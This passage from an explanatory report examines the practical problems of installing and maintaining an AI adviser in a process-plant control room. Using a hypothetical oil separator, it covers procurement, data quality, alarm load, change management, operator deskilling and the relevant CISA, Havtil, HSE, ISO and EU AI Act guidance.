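The pressure transmitter shows the error. Its stated failure rate is 500 per million hours. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, a component with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ survives with probability

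$$e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-0.0005 \times 8760} \approx 0.0125$$

Wen's table gives 1.25% as the probability of failure, when it should be 98.75%. The table repeats this error for all six components, so the control valve, which has the highest failure rate, appears to be the most reliable part of the system. The corrected probabilities imply that, without repairs, the control system and the shutdown system would both be almost certain to fail within the year.

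The failure rates also look wrong, since few plants would accept a transmitter that lasted less than three months on average. If they were meant to be failures per billion hours, the accident probability from equipment alone would be about 4.6 in ten thousand, roughly four times Wen's worst case with people included. But the two analyses would still use different failure data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the operator.

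## Why these systems are hard to install and maintain

A joint test measures one version of the AI adviser with one display and one group of operators, but all three change in a working plant. A hypothetical plant buys an adviser for its separator and keeps it for three years. Each step of the installation brings its own failures, and the person best placed to notice a failure is often someone who never sees the adviser's screen.

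### Buying the adviser

According to *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry*, an article by Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, companies like to buy finished products, even ones developed for other industries, because these products cut costs and are easier to connect to existing software. An AI adviser developed for water tanks could work well on the separator for months and still be unable to diagnose sand in the oil. A buyer comparing prices would not notice this gap, but a process engineer would if given a list of the faults the adviser can recognise.

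The regulator Havtil holds a company responsible for the risk even when the company buys the product. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports worrying examples, especially where the developers knew too little about major accidents.

Some buyers don't know what kind of technology they have. If they don't know whether a product learns, they won't know to ask how it will change. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 examples of AI use from British industry and from staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator. For most broad types of use, 6% to 11% of the answers about the underlying technology were "don't know", but for camera systems the figure was 23.5%. The survey recruited mainly through LinkedIn, so the percentages don't represent British industry.

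The fullest advice on buying these systems comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries. (Operational technology means the computers and equipment that run physical processes.) The agencies recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI in their products and to tell customers when they find that it can give improper advice. They also recommend that the plant be able to switch AI features off, and that it ask whether the product works without a permanent connection to the vendor.

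Their worked example, an imaginary system that predicts generator failures, shows how easily a buyer can leave safety vague. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits network use to 80%. Alarms must give context, be actionable and not tire operators. False alarms must be rare, but the example sets no maximum rate, so a plant that signed a contract on those terms could hold the vendor only to the savings.

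### Old instruments and records

CISA and its partners point out that many plants rely on older equipment without standard data formats. In the study by Chambers and colleagues, respondents reported difficulties with data quality and availability most often.

At the separator, problems could start with the historian, the database that stores past readings. To save space, a historian may keep a new reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.01 m, a calm oil level and a dead transmitter both appear as a flat line. The live signal would show small ripples if the transmitter were working, but an adviser trained on the stored readings can't learn the difference. A data scientist who had never seen the vessel might miss this problem, which an instrument technician would spot quickly.

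Maintenance records can also mislead when they are entered late. Suppose a technician flushes the transmitter at 10:20 but records the work at 18:00, when the shift ends. In the combined data, the reading appears to recover more than seven hours before the repair. An adviser trained on many such records could learn that this fault clears by itself and recommend waiting.

Delay is harder to notice, because in steady operation the level from 30 seconds ago is almost the same as the current one. In Wen's simulated spill, the vessel overflowed 20 seconds after the valve broke. At that moment, an adviser running 30 seconds late would still have shown the level from before the break. Only a test with a fast change in level would expose the delay, and it has to run through the plant's real data connections, not on the vendor's laptop.

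### Alarms, displays and procedures

Suppose the adviser checks the separator once a minute and gives a false warning on 1% of its checks. Over the 720 checks in a 12-hour shift, it gives about seven false warnings, a tenth of the benchmark of 72 alarms. If a real level problem occurs once a month (every 60 shifts), operators get about 430 false warnings for each real one. CISA and its partners advise plants to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. Operators will notice the false warnings first, but they may respond by ignoring the adviser. An engineer who counts the adviser's warnings along with all the other alarms is more likely to get the problem fixed.

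The best evidence on displays comes from the simulated formaldehyde plant described in the previous section. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems that arose in experiments with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students at the Politecnico di Torino. Some had procedures on paper, some had them on a screen, and some had an AI adviser as well.

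One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because another button had the same colours. The researchers changed the shutdown button to blue, but another participant then pressed it while trying to close a window on the screen, because the close button was also blue. The change had recreated the original problem, and operators in a real plant would have discovered this only after shutting the plant down by mistake.

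Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. The original display had no button for acknowledging a suggestion, and some participants became so frustrated that they went back to the written procedures. The researchers added a purple button that turned white when pressed. This reduced the frustration, but participants often forgot to press it.

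The AI's advice also overlapped with the written procedures. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes became confused, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The same could happen at the separator if the procedure reads "reduce the inlet slightly and monitor" and the adviser gives "LV-101 to 45%". An operator would discover the mismatch during an upset. To prevent this, Amazu and colleagues recommend using the same names and the same number of decimal places everywhere, and giving an exact waiting time instead of "monitor for a while".

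Another recommendation is to hide the AI's suggestions until the operator chooses to look, and to encourage operators to use them only when they can't solve the problem alone. This would reduce anchoring, but an operator who is confidently wrong would never open the advice. Some participants turned to the AI because they were short of time, and an extra click would slow them down.

These are observations of people who had an hour's training, and most don't include counts. They show which mistakes can happen but not how often. A plant could cheaply repeat the exercise with its own operators before it starts using the adviser.

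### Separation from the shutdown system

The adviser must not be able to change the separator's automatic shutdown, which relies on its own transmitter, LT-101B. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant.

Even with a one-way connection, the adviser can affect the shutdown through the operator. Suppose LT-101B correctly shows a high level while LT-101A has drifted low. The adviser relies on LT-101A, so it diagnoses a fault in LT-101B and recommends bypassing it for repair. The operator does so, and the vessel loses its last automatic protection. A cybersecurity audit would find nothing wrong, because the AI never sent a signal to the shutdown system. The person most likely to catch the mistake is a supervisor who has to sign for every bypass and checks the gauge before signing.

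Giving the adviser the reading from LT-101B would help it detect this kind of drift. But its advice could then also be wrong whenever LT-101B is, so the plant should not count the adviser as a check on the shutdown.

### Changes to the plant and the model

Management of change is the formal review a plant carries out before it changes equipment, materials, procedures or control software. The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, which operating procedures need revision, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before start-up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the design specification, such as a new valve with the same specification as the old one.

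It is hard to say whether a retrained model is a replacement in kind. If its specification is "at least 95% accurate", every version that reaches 95% qualifies, however differently it behaves. Suppose the first version gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the vendor's update gets 40 wrong. The update might have corrected 35 old mistakes and made 25 new ones. An operator who had learned to doubt the adviser whenever a certain pump starts would now doubt good advice and trust bad advice somewhere else, even though accuracy had risen from 95% to 96%.

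A better review would run the same cases through both versions and list every answer that changed. Here the list would have about 60 cases, few enough for an engineer to read. The plant needs stored past inputs to do this, so the logs that CISA and its partners recommend would be useful for these reviews as well as for investigating accidents.

Vendors may also update a model faster than the plant can review the changes. If updates arrive every month and each review takes six weeks, the plant can finish 26 reviews in three years while 36 updates arrive. It could review several updates together or skip some, but only if the vendor lets it keep the old version. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the plant may not learn of an update until an operator mentions that the advice has changed.

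Even if a model is never updated, it can become less accurate when production changes, for instance when a new well brings more sand. A routine repair can also make the adviser's data wrong. Suppose a technician replaces the oil-level transmitter with one whose full signal means 1.2 m instead of 1.0 m, and updates the scaling in the control system but not in the adviser. When the oil is at 0.60 m, the adviser reads 0.50 m. An operator might notice the different readings on neighbouring screens. Reviewing the new transmitter should have revealed the error earlier, provided the checklist included the adviser.

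The plant also cannot repeat every test for every update. Repeating the previous section's 29 joint tests every month would mean 348 tests a year, or 116 hours at 20 minutes each. A plant will have to reserve full joint tests for larger changes, such as a new display or different answers on dangerous cases, and there seems to be no accepted rule for deciding which changes are large enough.

CISA and its partners suggest putting recommendations from passive AI systems through the plant's existing change management process. That process works for advice to replace a transmitter next month, but it is too slow for advice to close a valve in the next two minutes, which is the kind the adviser at the separator gives.

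Updates also have to fit around the shift rota. Staffing one control room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four operators working 42 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Amazu and colleagues recommend retraining operators after each update, especially when terms change. The plant then has to either train all four before switching over or let some of them work with a version they haven't been trained on.

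### Staffing and the loss of skill

By the second year the adviser is saving time, and managers may want to use that time. Suppose two plant areas each produce 72 alarms a shift, and an operator takes four minutes to deal with an alarm alone and two with the adviser. The plant puts both areas under one operator, who spends 288 minutes of a 720-minute shift on alarms, or 40%. If the adviser fails, the same alarms take 576 minutes, or 80%, and a process upset could easily require more time than the operator has left. CISA and its partners recommend having a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. After the merger, the plant's procedures still include that fallback, but there is no second operator to carry it out.

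Easier alarms had also given operators a chance to recover. Field research at a European insurance company found a similar effect among helpdesk staff. After a chatbot took over the simple enquiries, staff lost the easy calls that had given them a break between distressing ones, and some showed signs of emotional fatigue. Control room work is very different, but an adviser that handled all the simple cases would also leave operators with only the hard ones.

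Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew heavily on process control, that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator must then take over when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine work that kept those skills fresh. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors never get this practice.

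Operators with an AI adviser still move the valve themselves, so the skill they risk losing is diagnosis. If the separator has one level problem a month, shared equally among four operators, each sees three a year. If they accept the adviser's diagnosis 95% of the time and work out the rest themselves, each makes an independent diagnosis about once in seven years. If 15% of operators leave and are replaced each year, nearly 40% of the crew will never have run the separator without the adviser by the end of the third year.

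The clearest recent measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured skill in visual search, which may fade at a different rate from skill in fault diagnosis.

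There seems to be no comparable figure for process plants. Respondents told Chambers and colleagues that they saw deskilling as a risk, but their answers don't measure any loss of skill. HSE plans research in 2026/27 on how handing mental work to AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

Nobody will notice skills fading while the adviser works, so the plant should measure the loss by timing its operators on simulated faults without the adviser, before installation and every year afterwards. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. This maintains a useful habit, but operators who can tell that the adviser is wrong still need practice in working out the correct answer themselves.

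Practising without the AI adviser is riskier on the running plant than on a simulator, because operators lose the adviser's help during those shifts. A simulator avoids this risk if someone keeps it up to date with both the plant and the model.

### Reports from working plants

No one seems to have published a measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how an AI adviser or language-model assistant affected safety in a working process control room. The available accounts describe what companies use and what they intend.

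The collection by Chambers and colleagues includes the closest match to the separator: AI that adjusts fill-level limits as conditions change and monitors for overpressure. It is unclear from the description whether an operator approves each new limit. If nobody does, a level of 0.70 m could be safe in the morning and an alarm condition in the afternoon, and an operator could no longer judge the reading from memory.

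In the whole collection, 21% of the examples involved controlling plant or equipment, but that figure includes robots and quarry vehicles. The researchers removed 47 entries that were duplicates, wish lists or complaints about AI. Some of the complaints may have come from people who had bad experiences with it, so the collection is a poor guide to how often these systems fail.

In Havtil's *AI on human terms*, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, head of organisational safety and human factors at the oil company Equinor, says that critical thinking and human control are crucial, and that the company cannot install technology and expect people to adapt to it. This policy is sensible, and Equinor has long experience of hazardous plant, but his account gives no incident rates or response times that would show whether the policy works.

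### Guidance and national regulators

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners makes humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It also warns unusually firmly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, but it doesn't define what counts as making a decision. A language model that summarises 40 alarms in three lines doesn't make a decision itself, but if it omits the alarm that matters, it largely determines what the operator will do.

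The guidance also calls for plants to set performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but does not suggest any. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is unclear whether techniques for explaining AI are adequate for industrial plants.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is closer to plant engineering. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An AI adviser fits none of these neatly, because it controls no equipment and can affect the safety function only through a person. If the plant counts the operator's response to alarms as a protection layer, the adviser influences that layer but is not part of it.

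TR 5469 offers information and good practice but no mandatory requirements, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the part with worked examples closed in April 2026. Until the new specification is published, a plant can't use it to settle a dispute with a vendor.

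The health and safety law that HSE enforces in Britain already covers AI, because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. An employer must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on what this means for AI.

Havtil also describes its rules as performance-based and technology-neutral, and lists human oversight among the elements of responsible AI. Havtil staff members Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) argue that AI brings more uncertainty than other technologies in development, deployment and maintenance, and that companies need to manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life.

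Rules of this kind still apply when the technology changes, and they cover a system's later years as well as its first. But neither regulator sets a rate at which operators must catch the AI's mistakes. Each plant has to choose its own rate and defend that choice, probably after something has gone wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The EU postponed these duties in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws in section A of Annex I.

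Neither list covers process plants as a whole. The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The product route applies when the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess the product.

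| AI system | Likely position under the Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a power station or gas network | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component built into pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Adviser added to a chemical reactor or refinery column | Usually on neither list | No high-risk duties |
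| Adviser added to an oil and gas separator | Unclear | 2 December 2027, if it counts |

How the Act applies to the separator is unclear for two reasons. The Act doesn't say where the supply of gas begins, so a vessel at a wellhead may or may not count as part of it. It is also open to dispute whether a system that only gives advice is a safety component. A vendor could say that the operator makes the decision and the shutdown system provides the protection. An inspector could reply that a wrong recommendation endangers people, and the experiments on automation bias would support that view.

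For systems that count as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

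This covers much of what can go wrong at the separator, but Article 14 sets no standard for how well the oversight has to work, such as a minimum share of wrong recommendations that an operator must catch or a maximum number of alarms per person. The AutoCAMS experiments showed that awareness is also a weak safeguard. A stop button adds little protection when the system only gives advice and doesn't move valves, and pressing it during an upset removes help that the plant may have relied on when it set its staffing.

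Under the Act, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A plant could apply the same idea to management of change by agreeing beforehand which data may be used to retrain the model, which tests it must pass and how much its answers may change. Updates within those limits would get a short review, and any others would get a full one.

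The transition rules are less helpful. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from most of the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An adviser that is retrained every month might never change significantly in a single update and still be a different system after three years. The rule could also encourage vendors to sell early and describe every update as minor.

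### When a simpler tool is safer

CISA and its partners advise plants to consider whether an established tool meets their needs before they choose AI. The comparison alarm described earlier, which uses two transmitters, is enough for the separator's drifted transmitter. With a third transmitter, the controller could use the middle reading and ignore the drift without anyone intervening. Engineers can test this arrangement completely, it never needs retraining, and operators don't have to decide how far to trust it.

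It also has limits. Sand could foul all three transmitters at once, and correct level readings don't show whether the outlet is blocked or a surge is passing through. A plant might want an adviser for those questions.

Systems built from simple rules also become hard to maintain as the number of rules grows. The formaldehyde simulator has 80 alarms, which form 3,160 possible pairs. A team that tried to write a rule for every important combination would soon have a system that nobody fully understood, and each change to the plant could invalidate some of its rules. Changes to rules are still easier to review than changes to a retrained model, because a reviewer can read a changed rule and see what is different but can learn almost nothing from the changed numbers inside the model.

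Havtil's *AI on the fast track* strengthens the case for keeping simple equipment even where AI is useful. The more capable and complex a system is, the harder it is for users to understand its limits and monitor it reliably. Havtil therefore wants unsafe conditions to be detectable without relying on the AI, and asks the industry to explore ways to detect them automatically. At the separator, the comparison alarm and the shutdown on LT-101B already provide some of this independent detection.

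When engineers can specify the right response in advance, as with a vessel about to overflow, plain automation is faster and easier to verify than an AI adviser working with an operator. An adviser is easier to justify for slow problems with several possible causes, where the operator has time to check its suggestions and a wrong one wastes an hour's work rather than causing a spill.

A plant can also start with rule-based AI and add machine learning later. AIChE's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Studies* recommends this order for safety studies because most plant data has no labels, but it suits a control room too. A year with the comparison alarm would give the separator's engineers a record of real faults with confirmed causes. They could then test an adviser on the faults the alarm had missed. If the alarm had missed hardly any, they would have little reason to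 buy an adviser.
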